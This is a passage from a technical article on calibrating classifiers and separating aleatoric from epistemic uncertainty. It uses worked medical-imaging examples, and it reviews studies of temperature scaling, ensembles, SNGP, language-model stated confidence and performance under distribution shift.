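$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Log loss is the average of $-\ln p_y$, the quantity that training reduces. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper scoring rules, meaning their expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones.

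Suppose three programs sort pictures that are half cats and half dogs.

| Program | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| C | 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The ECE does not distinguish A, which guesses, from B, which is usually right. The other two scores do. With two categories, answers with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$ have an expected Brier score of

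$$2(c-a)^2 + 2a(1-a)$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second shrinks as the classifier gets better at telling the two categories apart (discrimination). For C the terms are 0.016 and 0.18. Log loss rises more steeply than the Brier score when a classifier is confidently wrong. A wrong answer at 99% adds 4.6 to the sum and one at 99.99% adds 9.2, while the Brier score for a single answer never exceeds 2.

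C beats A on both scores despite its worse calibration, because both scores combine calibration with accuracy. A good Brier score is therefore not evidence of good calibration unless the accuracy is also known.

### How a good average can hide a close pair

Suppose the skin classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence. Half are keratosis calls, of which 98% are right, and half are mole calls, of which 82% are right. In total, 490 + 410 = 900 are right, or 90%, so the ECE is 0. But the keratosis calls are underconfident by 8 percentage points and the mole calls are overconfident by the same amount. Computing the gap between confidence and accuracy for each label before averaging gives an error of 0.08.

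The classifier is overconfident where its mistakes are more dangerous. In its confusion matrix, 190 of the 240 lesions wrongly called moles were melanomas. If the same proportion holds for wrong mole calls made at 90% confidence, about 14% of all lesions called moles at that confidence are melanomas, although the stated probabilities leave at most 10% for melanoma and keratosis together.

Gupta and Ramdas found the same pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-10. Among its predictions with a confidence of 50% to 60%, overall accuracy almost matched the mean confidence of 54.5%, but the network was right about 20% of the time when it chose one category and about 90% when it chose another. Few predictions were this uncertain, since nearly 92% had a confidence of 90% or more. Among those, accuracy and mean confidence differed by about 1 percentage point overall, but by about 5 for one of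 the ten categories.

Across four networks, calibration error computed separately for each label was often two to three times the usual expected calibration error (ECE). Some of that difference may be due to chance, because splitting predictions by label makes the groups smaller. Still, anyone who relies on a classifier to separate two similar categories should ask for the calibration of each label.

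### Correcting the probabilities

Calibration can be improved after training without changing the network. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose, divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 2$. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

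Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using a single number fitted on held-out examples, removed most of the calibration error in the networks that Guo and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, it reduced one network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. The held-out examples must resemble the inputs in use, since calibration can be lost when the inputs change. Temperature scaling also barely changes which answers are the least confident, so it does little to improve a system that leaves those answers to a person.

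A single $T$ also cannot correct errors that differ between labels. If the keratosis and mole calls above have similar logits, any $T$ that lowers the stated probability for mole calls to 82% also lowers it for keratosis calls, where it was already too low. More flexible methods can treat the labels differently, but they have more parameters to fit.

| Method | Numbers to fit for $K$ categories | What it adds |
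|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Raises or lowers all confidence together |
| Platt scaling | 2 (two categories only) | Can also favour one category over the other |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | A multiplier and an offset for each category |
| Matrix scaling | $K^2 + K$ | Lets the logit of one category affect another |
| Binning by label | $K$ × number of groups | A separate correction for each label and confidence range |

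Platt scaling is the oldest of these and converts a single score $z$ into the probability $1/(1 + e^{-(az+b)})$. With $b = 0$, it is the same as temperature scaling for two categories. The offset $b$ helps when a classifier consistently overstates the probability of one category. For example, Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, while temperature scaling leaves it at 50% for any $T$.

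Matrix scaling for 100 categories has 10,100 numbers to fit, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out pictures to fit them with. Matrix scaling raised the ECE of the network above from 16.5% to 25.5%. Kull and colleagues avoided this by penalising large offsets and large effects of one category on another. Over 14 networks, their version had the best average rank on log loss and vector scaling had the best on classwise calibration, with temperature scaling behind both. The improvement over temperature scaling could be small. One network's log loss fell from 0.428 to 0.225 with temperature scaling and to 0.222 with the penalised matrix scaling.

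Gupta and Ramdas recommend binning by label, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy on held-out examples that the classifier gave the same label and a similar confidence. In the example, this would change "mole, 90%" to 82% and "keratosis, 90%" to 98%. Binning by label typically gave a lower label-by-label error than temperature scaling. The held-out set must contain enough cases of every label, which are hardest to collect for rare diseases.

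### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Small networks of the early 2000s were often well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the confidence of the larger, more accurate networks in use by 2017 typically exceeded their accuracy by several percentage points. They could not establish the cause but describe a plausible mechanism. Once a large network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse.

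However, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the most accurate designs, such as the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated. The amount of training data did not explain this, since one network of an older design had an ECE between 0.018 and 0.019 whether it first trained on 1.3 million images or on 300 million. The researchers suspect that the network's design matters more.

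Some newer networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for three designs on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. When a doctor reviews uncertain cases, underconfidence is the safer error, but it gives the doctor more cases that did not need review.

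Which designs were best calibrated also depended on the type of image. On four collections of medical images, including magnified photographs of skin, convolutional networks (an older type that looks for local patterns) were consistently better calibrated than transformers. A hospital therefore can't infer the size or direction of a classifier's calibration error from results on everyday photographs.

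### When people disagree about the label

Calibration is usually measured against one correct label per input. Suppose six of ten doctors call a lesion a mole and four call it a melanoma, and the test set records only the majority label, "mole". Against that label, a classifier that states 95% mole and 5% melanoma has a Brier score of 0.005 (lower is better), and one that states 60% and 40% has a score of 0.32. Against the doctors' split, the scores are 0.245 and 0. A correction fitted to majority labels therefore favours the first classifier and hides the doctors' disagreement.

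Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters. The study used CIFAR-10 photographs with an average of 51 human labels each, and sentence pairs with 100 judgments each on whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For three image networks and three language networks, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the distributions of human labels. Dogah then measured the difference between the two resulting Brier scores against those distributions, on examples used for neither fit.

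The temperature fitted to single labels did worse than the one fitted to human distributions in all nine combinations of network and data. The average difference was 0.003 for photographs, where people mostly agreed, and 0.079 for sentences. The temperature fitted to human distributions was about 1.3 times as high as the other for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentences. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, gave similar results, so the problem is not confined to temperature scaling.

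The difference was always positive, as expected, because one temperature was fitted to the same target and score used in the test. The large differences for sentences may also have arisen because the single labels came from ordinary sentence pairs, whereas the test pairs were unusually ambiguous. For one network, the temperature fitted to single labels gave an ECE of 0.241 on the test pairs, compared with 0.041 for the temperature fitted to human distributions. The mismatch between the sentence pairs could account for much of that gap.

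Dogah also reports that the difference grew with network size for photographs and for one of the two sets of sentences. The evidence is weak, because the difference for photographs grew from 0.002 to 0.003, and in that set of sentences the largest network was also the least accurate, at 53% against 75% for the smallest.

The study shows that a classifier can look well calibrated against majority labels and still give probabilities far from the range of human opinion. Collecting several labels for each held-out example would reveal this gap, and correcting it needs no retraining. But matching human opinion is not always the right goal, because people can miss information that an image contains. They struggled with the small CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, even though a network could recover the reference labels from them. Where a biopsy can settle the diagnosis, the probabilities should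 match the biopsy results rather than the split among doctors.

### Confidence stated by language models

A program can measure a language model's confidence from the softmax probabilities of the tokens in its answer, or a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not match the token probabilities.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared written confidence with token probabilities on the same answers. Written confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on average, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, had an expected calibration error of 0.783 for written confidence and 0.497 for token probabilities.

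Token probabilities can be just as uninformative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about pictures and found a mean confidence of 99.9% but an accuracy of 55.6%. All 2,000 answers had a confidence of at least 90%. The paper notes that part of this overconfidence may come from how it combined token probabilities over short answers. Lowering the confidence of every answer to 55.6% would remove the ECE, but because every answer would then have the same confidence, it still wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones.

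Larger models do better, though unevenly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among answers that OpenAI's model rated 90 or higher, the average rating was about 98, but only about 82% were right. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one, where the evidence was buried. Across all six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers in the harder condition were rated about 80 or higher. The gap between confidence and accuracy in OpenAI's model is better evidence of overconfidence than this percentage, which even a calibrated model could produce if most of its ratings were high.

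*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored their written confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline. Two models did better than the human tester, but this is little evidence about how models compare with people in general. More reasoning usually helped. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for questions about pictures, where most models were overconfident but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was well calibrated.

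Models appear to contain some of the information needed for better confidence ratings. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear measurement of a model's internal values gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer was right. The model's stated confidence depended on an almost unrelated pattern in the same values. Adjusting these values so that the stated confidence followed the estimate reduced the calibration error.

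Training can also make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised overconfident errors made a model much less confident when it was wrong, without reducing its reasoning accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematical problems. Calibration also improved on two collections of science and general-knowledge questions, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

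*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that such gains may not carry over to specialised subjects, and that people may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average. A clinic that wanted to use a language model's answer of "90% mole" would have to compare such answers with confirmed diagnoses of its own patients, and check the mole answers separately from those for other diagnoses.

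## Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge

A classifier may give "mole" and "melanoma" 50% each because the photograph fits both equally well, or because the training data included few lesions of that kind. The first problem calls for a better picture or a biopsy, and the second for a doctor who has seen such lesions before and for more training examples.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance in the relation between input and label, and epistemic when it comes from ignorance of the best model. Their examples are, respectively, a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

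More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a second measurement can separate classes that overlap on the first, so which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the measurements the classifier receives.

### Splitting the entropy

One cannot tell from a single list of probabilities whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input or a lack of knowledge. The usual remedy is to compare predictions for the same input from several models that all fit the training data. If every model gives 50/50, the input looks ambiguous. If the models give confident but different answers, the training data did not determine the answer.

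Entropy turns this comparison into numbers. The entropy of a list of probabilities $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when one category has all the probability. With two categories, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. For $M$ models with the average prediction $\bar{p}$, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard decomposition:

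$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log_2 \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar{p}_k}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic part is the mutual information, which measures how far those predictions lie from their average. Here are three cases with two models and two categories.

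| Situation | Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close pair that the input does not separate | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An input on which training left the models free to differ | 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| An unknown class that both models mistake for the same known one | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 both for the close pair and when the models disagree, so only the decomposition distinguishes these cases. The decomposition does not help with the unknown class, because both models are confident and agree, so neither kind of uncertainty is high enough to flag the input. This can easily happen when the models learned the same features from the same labels, as with the earlier network whose features mixed up cats and dogs.

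The formula is mathematically correct, but Wimmer and colleagues object to how researchers interpret its terms. A classifier that knew nothing about an input might consider every probability of melanoma from 0% to 100% equally plausible. The formula then gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. This epistemic figure is lower than the one for the two models that give 99/1 and 1/99. The aleatoric term is also unreliable whenever the models disagree. For those two models it is 0.08 bits, but at least one of them is badly wrong, so this value is little evidence of how ambiguous the input is.

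With two categories, the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot add up to more than 1 bit. An input with an aleatoric part of 1 bit must therefore have an epistemic part of 0, even if it is both blurred and unfamiliar. Models that give 70/30 and 30/70 have an epistemic part of only 0.12 bits. Calibration also changes the split, without any further training. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ turns 99/1 into 91/9 and lowers the epistemic part for the two disagreeing models from 0.92 to 0.56 bits.

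Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two categories of uncertainty are too few. Researchers have used "epistemic" for three quantities that can differ: the spread of predictions, the information a new label would give about a model's parameters, and an input's distance from the training data. In their account, irreducible uncertainty is what would remain after training on unlimited data, and the aleatoric term in the formula is only an estimate of it and can be highly inaccurate.

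### Methods for obtaining several predictions

The decomposition requires a range of plausible predictions, and methods differ mainly in how they produce it. The most direct method is a deep ensemble, in which a developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights, runs each new input through all of them, and applies the formula above to their predictions. Training and using ten copies takes about ten times as much computation as one network. Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles usually have only five to ten members for this reason, and that such a small sample can miss plausible predictions and distort the epistemic estimate in particular. Ensembles also provide scores for deciding when to decline to answer, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines this use.

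An ensemble gives little information if its members are too similar. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested a design for text that needs less computation, in which several output layers share one language model. Five output layers with different training settings gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen with the same settings, whose predictions converged. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the epistemic estimate can also vanish as networks grow, a problem called epistemic collapse.

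Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so repeated passes of the same input give different predictions. Training takes no more computation than for an ordinary network with dropout, but each answer may take dozens of passes. All passes use the same underlying weights, and the spread of their predictions depends on the fraction of units the developer chose to switch off. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) found that this fraction substantially affected the quality of the epistemic estimate.

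A last-layer Laplace approximation can be added to a finished classifier. It keeps the features fixed and treats the last layer's weights as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The more a small change in a weight would worsen the fit to the training data, the narrower the distribution is for that weight. If the weights for one logit have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the input has features $\phi$, the variance of the logit is

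$$\text{Var}(z) = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$$

To classify an input, the method runs the feature extractor once, then either samples several sets of last-layer weights or uses an approximate formula. This takes little compute, but the variance depends on the input only through its features. If the extractor gives a dog the same features as a cat, the dog gets the same variance, however unfamiliar dogs are to the classifier.

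Distance-aware methods try to prevent such overlap. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The distances are between features, so the method helps only if different inputs keep different features. Many networks consist of layers that add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. Spectral normalisation restricts the weights during training so that the corrections for two inputs differ by at most a fraction $c$ of the distance between the inputs. If $c$ is below 1, it follows that

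$$\left\|\,(x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x'))\,\right\| \ge (1 - c)\,\|x - x'\|$$

Two different inputs then cannot have identical features. With $c = 0.5$, four such layers keep at least 6% of the original distance. SNGP needs only one network and one pass per input, but the developer must build in the restriction before training.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on tasks with known correct uncertainties. They took real inputs from 13 data sets but generated the outcomes from random functions with known noise. The outcomes were numbers rather than categories, so the results may not fully apply to classifiers. A variant of SNGP was among the best methods, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between its epistemic estimate and the correct values. A similar method without spectral normalisation reached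 0.38, though its output layer also differed. Adding spectral normalisation to four methods that depend on a single network's features, including the Laplace approximation, raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11, but it made no difference for ensembles or dropout.

Evidential networks learn to output the range of plausible predictions directly. For each category, the network computes a positive number $\alpha_k$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. The average probability of category $k$ is $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$, and a larger sum means a narrower range. With two categories, values of 1 and 1 make every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible, while values of 100 and 100 leave only probabilities near 50% plausible. The average is 50/50 in both cases, but the epistemic part is 0.28 bits for values of 1 and less than 0.01 bits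 for values of 100.

Evidential networks need only one network and one pass, so they take among the least computation of these methods to run. Their weakness is in training. The probability of a single observed label depends only on the ratios of the $\alpha_k$, so ordinary labels do not determine their sum. The training loss must fix the sum in some other way, and the epistemic estimate depends on how it does so. In the tests by Wizgall and colleagues, an evidential network was among the worst methods for both kinds of uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found that evidential networks for classification were considerably better than an ordinary network at predicting which of their own answers were wrong, but less accurate.

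In a further experiment, Wizgall and colleagues found that the best method depends on how an input is unfamiliar. They trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red wines. Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines. They then repeated the test with red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, so that only unusual combinations of measurements could distinguish the red wines.

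| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| SNGP variant | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Evidential network | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The ensemble was the best of the 17 methods at equal distances because its members disagreed more about red wines. It still missed most of the available information, since a classifier trained on both kinds of wine reached 0.95.

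### Whether the two estimates measure different things

If the decomposition works, a blurred picture of a familiar object should have a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one, and a clear picture of an unfamiliar object should have the reverse. To check how often the estimates differ in this way, Mucsányi and colleagues applied the decomposition to 12 methods on ImageNet and ranked the test images by each estimate. The two rankings were strongly correlated for every method, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 12 methods had a correlation of at least 0.93.

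Some correlation between ambiguity and lack of knowledge is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45 and attributed the rest to the decomposition. They got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing two unrelated scores, the distance of an input's features from those of the training classes and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The distance score was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared on more severe ones.

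High correlations also occur outside photography. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used separate methods to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty, but one model's estimates of them still had a rank correlation of 0.91.

De Jong and colleagues reply that if the unfamiliar images in a collection also tend to be ambiguous, correct estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty must be correlated, so correlation alone is not a failure. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In another, they randomly replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. An estimate passes if it follows the classifier's error rate in the experiment meant to change that kind of uncertainty,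 but not in the other experiment.

For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed because it followed the error rate closely when the amount of data changed and hardly at all when the labels became noisier (a correlation of 0.015). The aleatoric estimate failed because it also followed the error rate when the amount of data changed (a correlation of 0.947). These results are averages over whole test sets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show whether the estimates are right for a single image. The label experiment also assumes that noisier labels leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, which is debatable because they make the best model harder to find and so should raise it.

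The same test went much worse for an ensemble whose three members started from one pretrained network, a common way to save training time. Its epistemic estimates were very small, and their correlation with the error rate under label noise was 0.985, compared with 0.312 for networks trained from scratch. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain some of Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet results. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 networks in that study were reportedly trained from scratch, and the correlations there were mostly even higher.

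Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer another explanation for the correlation between the estimates on CIFAR-10. They treat the distribution of about 50 human labels per picture as the truth and define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the part of a classifier's expected loss that a perfect classifier would avoid. In the earlier example, where ten doctors split six to four over a lesion, the classifier that stated 95% and 5% had a regret of 0.245, measured by the Brier score. Across the CIFAR-10 pictures, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87, so much of the correlation between the estimates may be real. ImageNet therefore provides stronger evidence against the decomposition, although the figure of 0.45 there relies on the models' own epistemic estimates.

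Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, could compare the estimates directly with correct values. They conclude that the problem is less severe than the 2024 study suggested, at least if epistemic uncertainty means only the range of functions that fit the data. Under that definition, true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42, while the estimates had a correlation of 0.36 for the ensemble, 0.46 for the SNGP variant and 0.57 for the evidential network. But when the definition also included the model's systematic errors, the estimates were more strongly correlated than the true values for every method. Most methods failed to capture these errors, for the same reason that two models that confidently make the same mistake show no epistemic uncertainty.

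Less correlated estimates are not necessarily more useful. Paplhám and colleagues looked for image collections in which the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty clearly differed, where having both estimates should help a system decide which inputs to answer. In the two they found, even the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal decisions than the better estimate alone. They also ranked 14 methods by how well they identified regret on CIFAR-10 and by how well they detected OOD images. The two rankings were almost unrelated, which is less surprising given that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data grow, whether or not unknown classes exist.

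High regret also does not reliably show which images to label next. On several collections, including plankton and trees, labelling the images with the highest true regret generally improved the classifier no more than labelling images at random. A new label is useful to the extent that it improves the classifier on all other inputs, and an image with high regret may be too unusual to help with many of them.

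For similar categories, it also helps to know which labels the models disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a contribution from each category. If one model assigns 60% to mole, 39% to melanoma and 1% to keratosis, and another assigns 39%, 60% and 1%, they disagree only about mole and melanoma. More examples of keratosis would be unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

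Newer designs train separate parts of a network for the two estimates instead of deriving both from the same predictions. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part to predict avoidable errors and another to predict lasting disagreement about labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without harming the predictions. The aleatoric part seems to need its own training target. In the study of shared language models, removing the component trained for this purpose reduced the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and human disagreement from 0.785 to 0.356 but did not change the epistemic estimate. This training requires data that record ambiguity, such as several labels for each example.

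## What classifiers do outside their training distribution

A new camera, a cloudy sky or a different hospital can change how familiar categories look. The classifier can still be correct, because the right label is still one of its options. But its accuracy usually falls, and its confidence often falls by much less.

### Features that stop working

One common cause of errors outside the training distribution is a feature that predicts the label only within it. Suppose a hospital photographed 90% of its melanomas with a ruler beside the lesion but only 10% of its moles. A classifier trained on these pictures could label every lesion with a ruler a melanoma and every other lesion a mole. It would be right 90% of the time, both in training and on test pictures from the same hospital. At a second hospital, where half of the melanomas and half of the moles are photographed with a ruler, it would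 be right 50% of the time.

A network that uses the ruler gets a lower training loss. If a lesion's appearance fits both diagnoses equally well, a ruler beside it raises the probability of melanoma to 90% at the first hospital. At the second hospital, the correct probability for the same picture is 50%. The change between hospitals is a pure covariate shift only for lesions whose appearance determines the diagnosis. For ambiguous lesions, the correct probability also changes, so methods that assume a pure covariate shift do not apply.

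Temperature scaling cannot correct the error if the held-out examples come from the first hospital. The network's 90% confidence is accurate there, so the best temperature is 1. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time at the second hospital, the temperature there should be about 5.4, but it can't be calculated from the first hospital's examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift.

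### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues looked for the same failure in recent networks that classify satellite and aerial images. They used 16 feature extractors with frozen weights. Eight had been trained on images of the Earth from above, seven on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They trained a new last layer on each extractor for each of four image collections, which had 10 to 45 categories. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per collection, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the image at level 1 and all of it at level 5.

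| Test images | Mean accuracy, all 16 | ECE, satellite and aerial training | ECE, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Low accuracy is expected under full cloud, since little of the ground is visible. The failure is that almost every network was overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew as the damage got worse. Temperature scaling made no useful difference. At cloud level 3 it changed the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the extractors trained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on everyday photographs.

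Ensembles of five last layers improved calibration for some networks. At cloud level 3, they lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.04 on average for the extractors trained on satellite and aerial images and by less than 0.01 for the others. One network's ECE fell by 0.18 at level 5, while another's rose by 0.03. The five members shared one set of features, so they all lacked any information about the cloud that the extractor did not capture. Ensembles of separately trained networks might do better, but the study did not test any.

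Replacing the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lowering confidence on every image would produce the same pattern, so this result is weak evidence that the layer detects clouds. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a user expects clouds.

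Clean test results were also a poor guide to which network to choose. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks by ECE and by accuracy, first on clean images and again at cloud level 3. The rank correlation between the clean and cloudy orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 for ECE and 0.39 for accuracy. These figures are imprecise because there were so few networks, but the correlation declined with severity for all three kinds of damage.

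The extractors trained on satellite and aerial images may have been more overconfident because their features changed less when the images were damaged. The similarity between the features of clean and damaged images averaged 0.82 for these extractors and 0.61 for those trained on everyday photographs. If the features barely change, the last layer's confidence is unlikely to fall much, even when the damage has removed the details that identify the category. Lehmann and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. One extractor, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least prone to confident errors, and the two groups also differ in design, size and training method.

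The clouds were artificial and the extractors' weights stayed fixed, so full retraining might give different results. But real changes of place, sensor and season also reduce accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of such changes, on which all the models lost roughly 15% to 20% of their performance and training on satellite images gave no advantage.

### Familiar objects that vision-language models miss

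It is hard to say what lies outside a vision-language model's training distribution, because these models learn from very varied pictures and many developers do not publish the training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pictures that give only weak evidence of the common objects in them, for example because an object is in the background or has an unusual shape.

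The benchmark uses collections of everyday and street photographs in which people had already labelled the objects. Two networks that match pictures with text, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture fitted the name of each object in it. A network flagged a pair of picture and name if the score was below 0.05 or if another name scored higher. Pairs that both networks flagged became the hard cases, and pairs that only one flagged became the easier ones. People checked a sample. Each model then answered whether the picture contained the object and, separately, whether it did not, so guessing gives 50%.

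| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one network | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

All ten models did much worse on the flagged pairs, and nine did worst on the hard cases. Many of the errors were missed objects. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard cases by about 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 14.

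These results show that high average accuracy can hide serious weaknesses with common objects, but they are poor evidence about unfamiliarity itself. Lin and colleagues selected the hard cases because two networks, CLIP and BLIP-2, had trouble with them, and some of the tested models use a version of CLIP as their vision encoder. The ranking rule as stated also flags at least four of the five objects in a street scene, even if all five are in plain view, because only one name can score highest for a picture. Using other pairs of scoring networks changed the accuracies of four models by no more than 2.2 points, so the result does not depend on CLIP and BLIP-2 specifically, but the replacements also matched pictures with text. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar objects of equal size and clarity would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of poor visibility. All ten models are also well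 behind the current generation.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift a classifier can be corrected exactly, without retraining, if its probabilities are accurate and the new class frequencies are known. By Bayes' rule, the probability of category $k$ is proportional to how often the category occurs, $\pi_k$, times how often it produces an input like $x$. If only the frequencies change, from $\pi_k$ to $\pi'_k$, it is enough to multiply each probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old and rescale the results to sum to one:

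$$p'_k = \frac{(\pi'_k / \pi_k)\, p_k}{\sum_j (\pi'_j / \pi_j)\, p_j}$$

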